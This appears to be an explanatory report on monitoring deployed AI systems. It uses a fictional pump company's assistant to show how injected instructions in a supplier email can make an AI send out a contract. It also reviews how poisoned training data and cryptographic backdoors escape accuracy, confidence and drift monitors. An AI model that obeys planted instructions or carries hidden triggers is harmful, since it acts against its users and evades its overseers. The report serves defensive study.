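# Monitoring the model and monitoring the whole system: how attacks on deployed AI escape accuracy and confidence checks

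## The parts of a deployed AI system and two ways of monitoring it

A deployed AI system is an AI model in real use, together with everything that feeds it and acts on its output: the data pipeline, the documents it draws on, the outside functions it can call, the user accounts, and the screen where people read its answers. The model is a mathematical function whose parameters a developer has fitted to data, and it is usually a small part of the system. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources on how organisations monitor such systems, and places much of the operational risk outside the model, in data dependencies, configuration, connecting code and the programs that use the output.

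Monitoring means collecting and analysing data from a running system to find out whether it still works as expected. Many operators concentrate on the model, tracking its accuracy, its confidence and changes in its inputs. These measurements are suited to detecting a model that degrades, but an attacker who enters the system through a document, a connected program or a stolen key may not need to degrade the model, so the measurements may not change. Whether any measurement changes depends on where the attacker entered and what the operator was recording there.

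### One request through a company assistant

A fictional company resells laboratory pumps. Its employees have an AI assistant that can read their email, search internal documents and send messages. Ines, who works in purchasing, asks it when the supplier will deliver the May order and tells it to let the warehouse know.

The application first fetches documents for the model to answer from, a step called retrieval. The search returns two emails from the supplier, the purchase contract and an internal note about warehouse hours, ranked by relevance to the question regardless of who wrote them. The application then joins these documents into one long text with the developers' standing instructions, Ines's question, notes saved from earlier conversations and descriptions of the available tools. A tool is an outside function the model can call, such as the company's mail service. The joined text,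 called the context, is all the model receives for this request.

The model produces more text from the context, one word fragment at a time. Part of that text is a proposed tool call to send the warehouse a message with the delivery date. The model cannot send anything itself, so ordinary program code reads the proposal and passes it to the mail service with an access token, a digital key that lets one service act in another on behalf of a user or company. The code adds the mail service's reply to the context, the model runs again, and Ines reads on her screen that the order arrives on 12 May and that the warehouse has the date. Because each result feeds into the next step, nobody fixed the full sequence of actions in advance. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about this whole class of systems.

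The training data entered much earlier. A company like this one commonly takes its model from a vendor. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes how vendors scrape much of their training text from public websites and then adjust the model with smaller sets of human-written examples. The pump company might have trained it further on its own old correspondence. None of this text is on the path of Ines's request. It affects the answer only through the model's parameters, so even a complete record of her request would contain no trace of a bad training document.

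A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that the operator trusts to different degrees. Chen and colleagues identify seven in systems of this kind. The table shows where they fall on the assistant's path and adds an eighth at the screen.

| Stage | What passes | Permissions in use | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and setup | Web text, example answers, the finished model, third-party tools | The vendors' own, then those of the staff who install the parts | Suppliers to company |
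| Question | Ines's words | Ines's login | User to assistant |
| Retrieval | Emails, contract, internal note | Ines's right to read her mail; the search service's account for documents | Outside content to assistant |
| Model output | A proposed action | None of the model's own | Planning to execution |
| Tool call | Recipient and message | The access token for Ines's mail; the account that runs the tool | Assistant to tool; running program to host machine |
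| Display | The answer, perhaps with links | Ines's browser session | Model output to screen |
| Memory | A note for next time | The assistant's storage account | This session to later ones |

The boundary at the screen comes from Vassilev and colleagues, who list output handling as a separate source of vulnerability because an application may use the model's text to fill part of a web page or to build a command that runs without human supervision. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, uses older security terms to state the general rule that the model is an untrusted generator of code and that something else must validate its output before anything executes it.

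The permissions column shows that the model holds no permissions, yet the text it writes can make the mail service act with Ines's authority. The access token covers any message to anyone, although she needed only one message to one colleague. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning access that a program inherits from the account it runs under, whether or not the task requires it. The assistant should meet the standard in *GreyZone* (2026) that access to a tool or resource "must remain subject to the application's permissions and the requester's authority". The requester here is Ines, not the supplier, even though two of the supplier's emails are in the context next to her question.

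Many companies now connect tools to their AI applications through MCP servers, programs that offer tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Independent developers write many of these servers, which adds another party to the system. Chen and colleagues point out that a tool may do more than its description says.

### Instructions and data in one text

Older software had a similar problem with mixing commands and content, and developers largely solved it. If a web form passes a customer's name to a database, a carelessly written program may run a database command that the customer typed in place of a name. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database engine can never run the name as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David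 C argues that language models offer no equivalent way to separate the two. The model only predicts the next fragment of text from the text so far. Developers can label the supplier's email as data and train the model to give such passages less weight. Both measures help, but the label is itself more text, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow it, which other text may overcome.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty of separating instructions from data to how a language model represents text. The model first converts each word fragment into a list of numbers. In a conventional model, that list is the same whether the fragment came from the developers' instructions or from a stranger's email, so the model has to infer from context whether the fragment is an instruction or data. The paper proposes applying a fixed rotation to the numbers for data,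 which marks the fragment's role from the first layer onward. This makes models harder to mislead, though some planted instructions still succeed. As developers build them today, language models have no *reliable* built-in separation between instructions and data.

Experts disagree about how closely prompt injection resembles database injection. Vassilev and colleagues call the flaws similar because in both cases data and instructions share a channel. David C accepts only an initial resemblance and calls the comparison dangerous. A database engine handles commands and stored values in inherently different ways, so a fix can enforce that difference. Because a language model makes no such distinction, David C doubts that anyone will ever cure prompt injection as completely. This caution is more useful to someone running a system now, since no complete cure is currently available.

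How much an outsider gains from this depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. The assistant can become a confused deputy, a program with legitimate access that an outsider induces to misuse that access. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) introduced the name with a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates other programs, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It would also write debugging output to any file a user named. When a user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, every permission check passed and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, but no way to specify which one applied to a given file.

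The company assistant is in much the same position. If one of the supplier's emails contains an instruction to forward the purchase contract, and the model makes the corresponding tool call, the mail service receives a valid request with a valid access token. Hardy's remedy was to give the program a separate permission for each file, which both identified the file and authorized writing to it. Such permissions would limit what the assistant can do, but they would not establish whose instruction a given tool call follows, because the model proposes each call from its whole context at once. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends limiting the damage they can do.

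### Attacks and ordinary faults

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data, or in the data it retrieves from, to change the model's behaviour. Someone might alter a web page that the vendor later scrapes, or add a false delivery schedule to the pump company's document store.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can install one by poisoning the training data or supplying a doctored model. Without the trigger, the assistant may answer Ines as well as before.

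In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them. The attacker doesn't need an account on the assistant, and the victim is often a user who asked an honest question.

Sources differ on what "data poisoning" covers. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for training data and discuss tampering with a retrieval store under indirect prompt injection. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit that works on software security, supports the wider sense used here, on the grounds that retrieved documents influence the model's behaviour just as training data does and so need the same protection. As a working distinction, this report calls it poisoning when a document gives the model false information, such as a wrong delivery date, and injection when a document gives it an instruction,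 such as an order to forward the contract.

A fault differs from all of these because nobody intends it. Suppose the assistant gives Ines the wrong date because an indexing job failed overnight and the search returned last year's contract. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes such failures as silent, meaning that the system makes a wrong decision without crashing or showing an error message. The failed job and the false schedule look identical on the screen, and a monitor that compares answers with the truth would react to both in the same way. But the errors from a broken indexing job aren't chosen to escape notice, whereas an attacker who knows what the operator measures can try to leave exactly those measurements unchanged.

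### What each scope of monitoring observes

Model-centric monitoring tracks a model's inputs, outputs and scores. The usual scores are accuracy, confidence (the probability the model assigns to its own answer) and drift (a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers). System-centric monitoring covers the model and the data, context, tool calls, permissions and network traffic around it.

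Suppose the supplier's email did carry the hidden instruction. The assistant tells Ines the correct date and informs the warehouse, but also sends the contract to an outside address. A monitor that records only the question and the answer would show a correct answer. Naveed and colleagues warn that operators who watch only the final response can miss "a correct answer reached through an unsafe action". A system-centric monitor would also record the message that sent the contract, its recipient and the supplier's email that preceded it. Ideally, it would link these records in a trace, which shows every step taken to serve one request.

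A log can record an attack without anyone recognising it. Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical hijacked coding assistant whose logs contain only legitimate-looking tool calls, because each call ran with the developer's own permissions. Detection still requires a person who knows, or a rule that specifies, that purchase contracts do not normally go to that address.

Most real programmes mix the two scopes of observation. Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industry and online retail. All seven groups recorded information both about the model or its predictions and about something outside it, such as the state of a data table, the actions taken on a prediction or the business outcome. However, the discussions mostly covered predictive systems and focused on ordinary faults, and the resulting catalogue of recorded information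 has no entry for permissions or network traffic. A programme can monitor much more than the model and still miss the places where an intruder would leave traces. Naveed and colleagues, whose review also covers newer assistants, found that monitoring concentrated on the step from prepared input to model output. They found no source that covered a whole production system.

Monitoring also differs from prevention, even when both happen at the same point in the system. A monitor records that the assistant sent the contract, while a preventive control stops the message before it leaves. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) separates an assistant's plan, the steps it could take to finish a task, from its policy, the steps it may take, and adds a component that checks a proposed action before it reaches the outside world. The policy can use labels attached to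 data or just a list of permitted recipients.

Monitoring remains necessary partly because measures that prevent attacks can also block legitimate actions. David C endorses a simple rule from an online exchange between two developers: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. At the pump company, this rule would stop the hidden instruction from working, because the supplier has no right to send mail from Ines's account. But it would also block the message Ines wanted to send to the warehouse, which depends on a date in the supplier's email, unless she approved it herself. A company that finds this too cumbersome will leave the permission in place and rely on noticing its misuse. To help detect misuse, David C suggests logging tool use and calls to other services, and potentially the model's full input and output. Attackers will probably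 need several tries to get an instruction right, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first sign of an attack.

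## What accuracy, confidence and drift monitors can detect

The standard measures for monitoring machine-learning models come from work on classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of categories. Suppose the pump company also runs a classifier that sorts customer emails into orders, repair requests and complaints. Its operators can measure how often it is right, how confident it is, and whether the emails still resemble the ones it learned from. The formulas for these measures show how much of the traffic an attacker has to affect before the results change.

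### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the correct answer, known as the label. For a sample of *n* emails that a person has labelled,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i=y_i)$$

Here ŷ is the model's category for an email, *y* is the person's, and the bold 1 equals one when they agree and zero otherwise. The result holds for the rest of the mail only if the sample is random, and then only within a margin of error.

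Confidence needs no labels. The classifier computes a score *z* for each of its *K* categories and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. The largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, is the confidence:

$$\hat{p}=\max_{k}\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of about 67%. Raising the first score to 4 raises the confidence to about 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed many confident mistakes to this sharp rise. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

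They nevertheless proposed confidence as a baseline for detecting errors, because wrong answers tended to get lower confidence than right ones even when both were high. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 97% of the time for digits, 93% for photographs in ten categories and 87% for photographs in a hundred, compared with 50% by chance. An operator can therefore send the least confident cases to a person without knowing any correct answers. The method was much worse at detecting unfamiliar input that resembled the training data. A model that had learned to label parts of speech in newspaper text was 93% confident, on average, about words from weblogs. When a newspaper word was paired with a weblog word, the model was more confident about the newspaper word only 61% of the time. An attacker who can make an input look ordinary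 would benefit from the same weakness.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into *M* bins by confidence, took the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions:

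$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose the classifier handles 1,000 emails. For 600 of them, its average confidence is 95% and its accuracy is 93%. For the other 400, its average confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 60%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10, or 5.2 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce its loss by raising its confidence. Dividing all the network's output scores by one number, chosen on held-out data, calibrated it well on most of their datasets. This method relies on later inputs coming from the same distribution as the held-out data, which somebody has to check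 in a deployed system.

### Measuring drift

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, separates three kinds of drift. Feature drift is a change in the inputs, such as more mail from hospitals. Prediction drift is a change in the mix of outputs, such as a rising share of complaints. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. For instance, if the company starts renting out pumps, an email about returning one may no longer be a complaint. Concept drift usually makes the model worse, and it is hard to detect because the correct answers have changed.

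Banks have long used a simple statistic for the first two kinds, the population stability index. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe its use with credit scorecards, models that estimate the chance that a borrower will default. The analyst divides a feature into *k* groups and compares each group's share when the bank built the model (*q*) with its share now (*P*):

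$$\text{PSI}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(P_j-q_j)\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}$$

For the pump company's email, the calculation might look like this:

| Sender | Share in training data | Share this month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Universities | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Private laboratories | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.241 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. The private laboratories have doubled their share, but the change still counts as small on the index.

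du Pisanie and colleagues recount several criticisms of the index. The rule of thumb ignores the number of observations and the number of groups, although both affect how high the index goes by chance. If a group appears in one period and not in the other, the index is infinite. Ordinary significance tests have a different problem, which is that with enough data they react to trifles. In one of the paper's examples, the share of men among a bank's customers goes from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, a standard test rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed, with a p-value of 0.15%. The stability index for the same change is about 0.0001.

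Photographs and free text don't fall into a short list of groups. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) looked for tests that would work on such data. They altered sets of images by adding noise, rotating them or removing part of a category, and counted how often each test raised an alarm. The best method overall ran old and new images through an existing classifier and compared the output probabilities one category at a time. A company that already has a classifier can therefore also use it to detect drift.

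### Failures that change the numbers

These monitors work well when a change is large or affects much of the traffic. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the best method detected large shifts 54% of the time from 20 images and 96% of the time from 1,000. Samples of 100 images led to an alarm 64% of the time when every image was altered, but only 25% of the time when one in ten was. With 10,000 images, that second rate rose to 66%.

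Broken data feeds often produce changes of this size. If the company's mail importer drops the body of each email and passes on only the subject line, message length will collapse and confidence will probably fall. A simple check for empty fields would find the fault sooner. The alert won't always identify the cause, however. Leest and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose logs show a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. The cause could be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a fault in the data pipeline. The right response is to wait in the first case, retrain the model in the second and repair the pipeline in the third. To tell which case it is, the engineer needs the campaign calendar, market news and the pipeline's error logs, none of which come from measuring the model.

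These monitors can also detect crude tampering. In *Failing Loudly*, some images carried small alterations designed to mislead the classifier. When between a tenth and all of the images were altered, the best method raised an alarm 83% of the time from 1,000 images. According to the NIST (2025) taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning that degrades a whole model also usually shows up, as a large drop in accuracy and related scores. In an early attack on spam filters, the attackers planted training messages that were labelled as spam but full of words from legitimate email. The filters began to block legitimate mail, which anyone counting errors would notice. The taxonomy contrasts these attacks with targeted and backdoor poisoning, which affect only a small set of inputs.

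Rabanser and colleagues do not offer their method as a defence against a determined attacker. Many different inputs can produce the same model output, so an attacker could change the inputs without changing the distribution of outputs. They thought this was very unlikely to happen without an adversary. The reference data is another weakness. The NIST taxonomy describes attack detectors for industrial plants that operators retrain on recent measurements to keep up with normal changes in the machinery. An attacker who can influence those measurements can train the detector to accept the signals of a later attack. Refreshing a drift baseline from last month's traffic carries a similar risk.

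The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues suggests that drift in inputs and predictions is among the properties operators monitor most often, along with safety and operational measures such as response time. Typically a program computes a statistic, compares it with a threshold and sends an alert. Only two of the reviewed sources describe monitoring for concept drift. There is little evidence that monitoring tools work in practice. Of the 78 sources that present a method or product, 45 report no formal evaluation and nine report one in live production. The case for drift monitors therefore rests mostly on controlled experiments like those of Rabanser and colleagues, where the researchers knew what they had changed.

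### Late and missing labels

Measuring accuracy or calibration error requires labels, which may come too late to be useful. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank that accepts 100 customers whose predicted risk of defaulting within a year averages 5%. If the model is right, about five will default, but the bank must wait the full year to find out. Until then, it can only check whether its applicants resemble earlier ones.

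Other labels never arrive. Naveed and colleagues note that acting on a prediction can remove the evidence needed to check it. For example, a bank that refuses a loan does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. Fifteen of the review's sources report missing or late labels as a problem.

Operators commonly use drift as a substitute for accuracy, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier review of 136 studies by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025). But drift can occur without any loss of accuracy. When Rabanser and colleagues gave a classifier pictures of objects seen from new angles, their test correctly detected a shift, yet the classifier was as accurate as before. A monitor can also miss changes that cancel out. In a simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, one customer attribute shifted towards higher risk and another towards lower risk, so the average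 predicted risk hardly moved. An analyst who watched only that average would have missed both shifts.

A partial remedy is to label only a few well-chosen cases. *Failing Loudly* tested a method in which a second classifier learns to tell new inputs from old ones, and a person labels only the inputs it most confidently identifies as new. Labeling between a thousandth and a hundredth of the samples gave a good estimate of accuracy on the new data. The method worked because the harmful cases in those experiments looked unusual. It would not select a poisoned document or a triggered request that looks like everyday traffic.

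### Confidence in a free-text answer

Confidence has a less clear meaning for the assistant that answers Ines's questions. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and multiplying the probabilities of the fragments in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. But "12 May" and "the twelfth of May" are different strings with the same meaning, so the model divides its probability between them. A long answer can have a tiny probability just because there are many ways to word it.

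One solution is to measure confidence over meanings. The operator runs the same question several times, groups the answers that agree and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. If eight of ten runs give 12 May as the delivery date, the confidence is 80%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) investigates when this kind of confidence is calibrated, using models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. Its theory predicts good calibration for base models, which have learned only to continue text, when they answer in a few words or a sentence. The prediction does not cover models trained further to follow instructions, or answers that a model reaches after writing out its reasoning. Commercial assistants are usually trained to follow instructions and often reason at length, so the operator would again need labelled questions to check their calibration.

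Many products instead use a second language model as a judge to grade the first model's answers for correctness, relevance or safety. Naveed and colleagues found this technique throughout the sources on generative AI, but 46 of those 50 sources come from outside the academic literature, including 33 product websites. The judge's grade substitutes for a human opinion, and they recommend comparing the judge's grades with human opinions across different models and over time.

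Even a good confidence measure covers only the model's answer. Ten runs may agree on 12 May because the supplier's email gives that date, whether or not it is correct. The measure also doesn't cover tool calls, such as the one that sent out the purchase contract.

### The arithmetic of a rare trigger

Suppose now that an attacker has planted a backdoor in the company's classifier. The model is normally 95% accurate. One request in 100,000 carries the trigger, and the model gets all of those wrong. Its accuracy over all requests becomes

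$$0.99999\times 95\%=94.99905\%$$

a fall of about 0.001 percentage points.

The company cannot label everything, so it draws a random sample of 10,000 requests. The standard error, the typical distance between the accuracy in such a sample and the true figure, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0022$$

or 0.22 percentage points, which is more than 200 times the size of the fall. The sample will probably contain no triggered request at all. The chance that it contains at least one is

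$$1-(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000}\approx 9.5\%$$

If it does contain one, the reviewers see one more error among roughly 500, a number that already varies by about 22 from sample to sample. The company would have to label about 2.1 billion requests for the fall in accuracy to be as large as two standard errors, even if it knew the normal accuracy exactly.

The other measures do no better. If the model's confidence on triggered requests stays the same, the expected calibration error can change by at most 0.001 percentage points. If the attacker's requests all came from private laboratories instead of hospitals, the population stability index would rise from zero to about 0.0000000007. The smallest share of altered data in the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues was 10%, which is 10,000 times the share here. One exception is a drift monitor that happens to count requests containing the trigger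 as a separate group. That group would be new, so the index would become infinite. But the operator would have to choose to count that feature, out of all the features an email has, before knowing about the attack.

All of these measures are averages that count every request equally. This is reasonable for ordinary faults, since one that affects one email in 100,000 does little harm. But an attacker can choose which emails to affect. If the classifier's output decides which invoices the company pays without further checks, a single triggered request may cost more than all of that month's routine errors.

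The company can improve its odds by changing what it samples or tests. The table assumes the same 95% accuracy wherever the trigger is absent.

| What people label | Triggered requests expected | Chance of at least one | Fall in accuracy (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random requests | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.001 | 0.22 |
| 300,000 random requests | 3 | 95% | 0.001 | 0.04 |
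| 10,000 from the riskiest 1%, which contains half the triggered requests | 5 | 99.3% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 from the riskiest 1%, which contains all of them | 10 | over 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 100 test requests that carry the trigger | 100 | 100% | 95 | 2.2 |

Enlarging the random sample enough to find three bad cases is expensive. Sampling by risk finds more of them with the original budget, provided that the attack falls within the group the company considers risky. Even then, the fall in accuracy is smaller than the standard error, so a chart of the weekly score would still look normal. The extra cases help when people read the individual errors, because ten mistakes that all contain the same odd phrase and release a payment are much easier to recognise than one.

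Targeted tests give the clearest result, because the model fails every test that includes the trigger. But testers have to guess the trigger or find it by other means, and an attacker will prefer one that nobody would think to try. Tests are more useful against triggers of a known type, or for checking a phrase that has already appeared in a suspicious case.

Naveed and colleagues recommend that people review uncertain cases, cases on which monitors disagree, high-risk decisions and some cases that no monitor flagged. Sampling by uncertainty is a weak choice against a backdoor because the model may be as confident about a triggered request as about any other. Sampling by risk avoids this problem because the company can select requests by their consequences, such as a payment, a message to an outside address or a change in someone's permissions. The company needs a record of what happened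 after each prediction to do this, which a log of the model's inputs, outputs and scores does not include.

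## Poisoned training data that leaves test scores unchanged

A backdoor that responds to one request in 100,000 barely changes a model's measured accuracy. Planting one may also take very little training data. Experiments published in October 2025 contradict the assumption in earlier work that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, each new generation of models would take more poisoned documents to attack, because larger models train on more text, and attacks on the largest would be impractical.

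### A constant number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, trained on about 10 or 40 per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text, meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and ordinary text otherwise. They trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

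They measured success by perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Here *p* is the probability of each of the text's *N* tokens, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The researchers compared continuations of 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

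The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the attack worked about as well on both. This may be because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the smaller share of poisoned data.

A second set of experiments used Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The researchers tested one of the backdoored models on eight standard benchmarks. Seven scores were within 0.6 percentage points of the clean model's, and the eighth, on a logic test, was one point lower. The clean model's published score on that test differed by 1.5 points from the score the researchers got when they reran it, so nobody would have taken a one-point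 drop for a sign of tampering. The researchers did not report the same comparison for the models that produced gibberish.

In a third set of experiments, the team poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The backdoor made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. This time a benchmark score changed. On 100 easy science questions, the original model got 95% right and a poisoned one got 75%. But a model fine-tuned on the same amount of clean data got only 50%, partly because the fine-tuning examples contained no multiple-choice questions. An operator would have noticed the drop and correctly blamed the fine-tuning, but would have had no reason to suspect the poison.

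Gibberish is easy to study because researchers can measure it during training, but it is not very harmful. It is also conspicuous, so an operator who scored each answer's perplexity, rather than the average across answers, would probably get an alert the first time someone used the trigger. A harmful answer in fluent English would not set off that alert. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as a malicious tool call in a particular situation, requires more poisoned documents.

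The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors survive a commercial model's full training. In a small simulation, they trained the language-switching models to answer German questions in English. Training on 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training cut it to close to zero for Pythia. However, this training targeted the behaviour they had planted. A vendor who doesn't know what an attacker planted would have to rely on general safety training, which might not cover it.

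The later results in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) are less reassuring. A backdoor survived later training on clean data in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and average benchmark scores stayed within one point of an unpoisoned model's. The poison made up 0.1% of the training data, a far larger share than in the 250-document experiments. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can plant a harmful behaviour that survives realistic training.

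### Medical misinformation without a trigger

Poisoning can also plant false information that affects answers to ordinary questions. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this for medicine in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content.

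*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the experiment, says the increase was in answers to adversarial prompts and that scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that popular open-source benchmarks for medical models also failed to identify the poisoned ones. This is probably because such benchmarks average over many topics, so a few worse answers about vaccines hardly affect the overall score. Labelled questions about vaccines might have revealed the problem, but the operator would have needed to suspect that topic.

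The 4.8% increase in harm was modest, whether relative or in percentage points, and it was measured in generated text, not in patients. Babatunde Carew, who reviewed the study for physicians, considered its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that neither adjustments after training nor retrieval of reference documents solved the problem. The outcome was better in the Pythia simulation, where the researchers knew exactly what to correct.

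*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, concludes from the study that benchmarks cannot be the main safety signal. It adds that, for assistants that search or use tools, instructions hidden in retrieved documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

### A backdoor that no test can find

The tests in these experiments missed the poison, but better tests might have found it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors escape every feasible test of a model's answers.

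Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model and secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can make a tiny change to any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and reverse the decision. In symbols, the dishonest training procedure produces a classifier *h̃* and a key. Given any application *x*, the key's holder can compute a very similar application *x′* such that

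$$\tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x)$$

where +1 means approval and −1 means refusal.

The construction relies on digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. The dishonest company builds this check into the model. An application that contains a valid signature activates the backdoor, and all others get the honest model's answer.

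The bank can submit as many applications as it has time for, but without the key it cannot feasibly find one on which the two models differ. Both models therefore have the same accuracy on any test set the bank could assemble, and a monitor comparing their answers would find no difference. Even a collection of past fraudulent applications would not help the bank construct another fraudulent application.

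The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it.
- The observer has limited computing power. With unlimited time, the bank could try every possible signature.
- The attacker trains the model. Someone who only slips documents into a web scrape cannot build a signature check into it.

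The proof covers an observer who can only submit inputs and read answers. Someone who has the model's weights (its numerical parameters) might recognise the signature check, because the researchers did not try to hide it there. They also built other backdoors that remain hidden from an observer with the weights and the training data. To plant these, the attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers. But this result applies to very simple networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that they have a single layer, with weights drawn from a known random distribution. A later method extends to language models, but it uses a form of program obfuscation that remains impractical.

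The theory is advancing, however. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows how to build a backdoor that even an observer with unlimited computing power cannot detect.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor when the vendor is dishonest. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but stays unchanged under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. The Pythia backdoor was not protected in this way.

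### Why poisoning alone is weaker

An attacker who can only poison data has less power than a dishonest trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. Let *V*(*x*) equal 1 if input *x* should activate the backdoor and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on a labelled sample *S*, and a simple check *B* reports whether the backdoor responds to a given input. The trained model can then serve as a copy of the rule:

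$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x),\qquad \Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$$

A backdoor is useful only if few ordinary inputs activate it by mistake and few triggers fail to activate it. When both error rates are low, the training procedure has learned from examples how to tell triggers from ordinary inputs, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. An attacker cannot use poisoned data to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

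Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. Both the attack and the reconstruction succeeded when the attacker's secret was a single position in the text, but performed no better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

Reconstructing a trigger rule helps a defender who already has examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from investigating an incident. A company that has kept records of requests and their consequences could recover the rule from known cases and search its logs for others. This does not help anyone notice the first incident, and Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists.

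### Removing a backdoor without finding it

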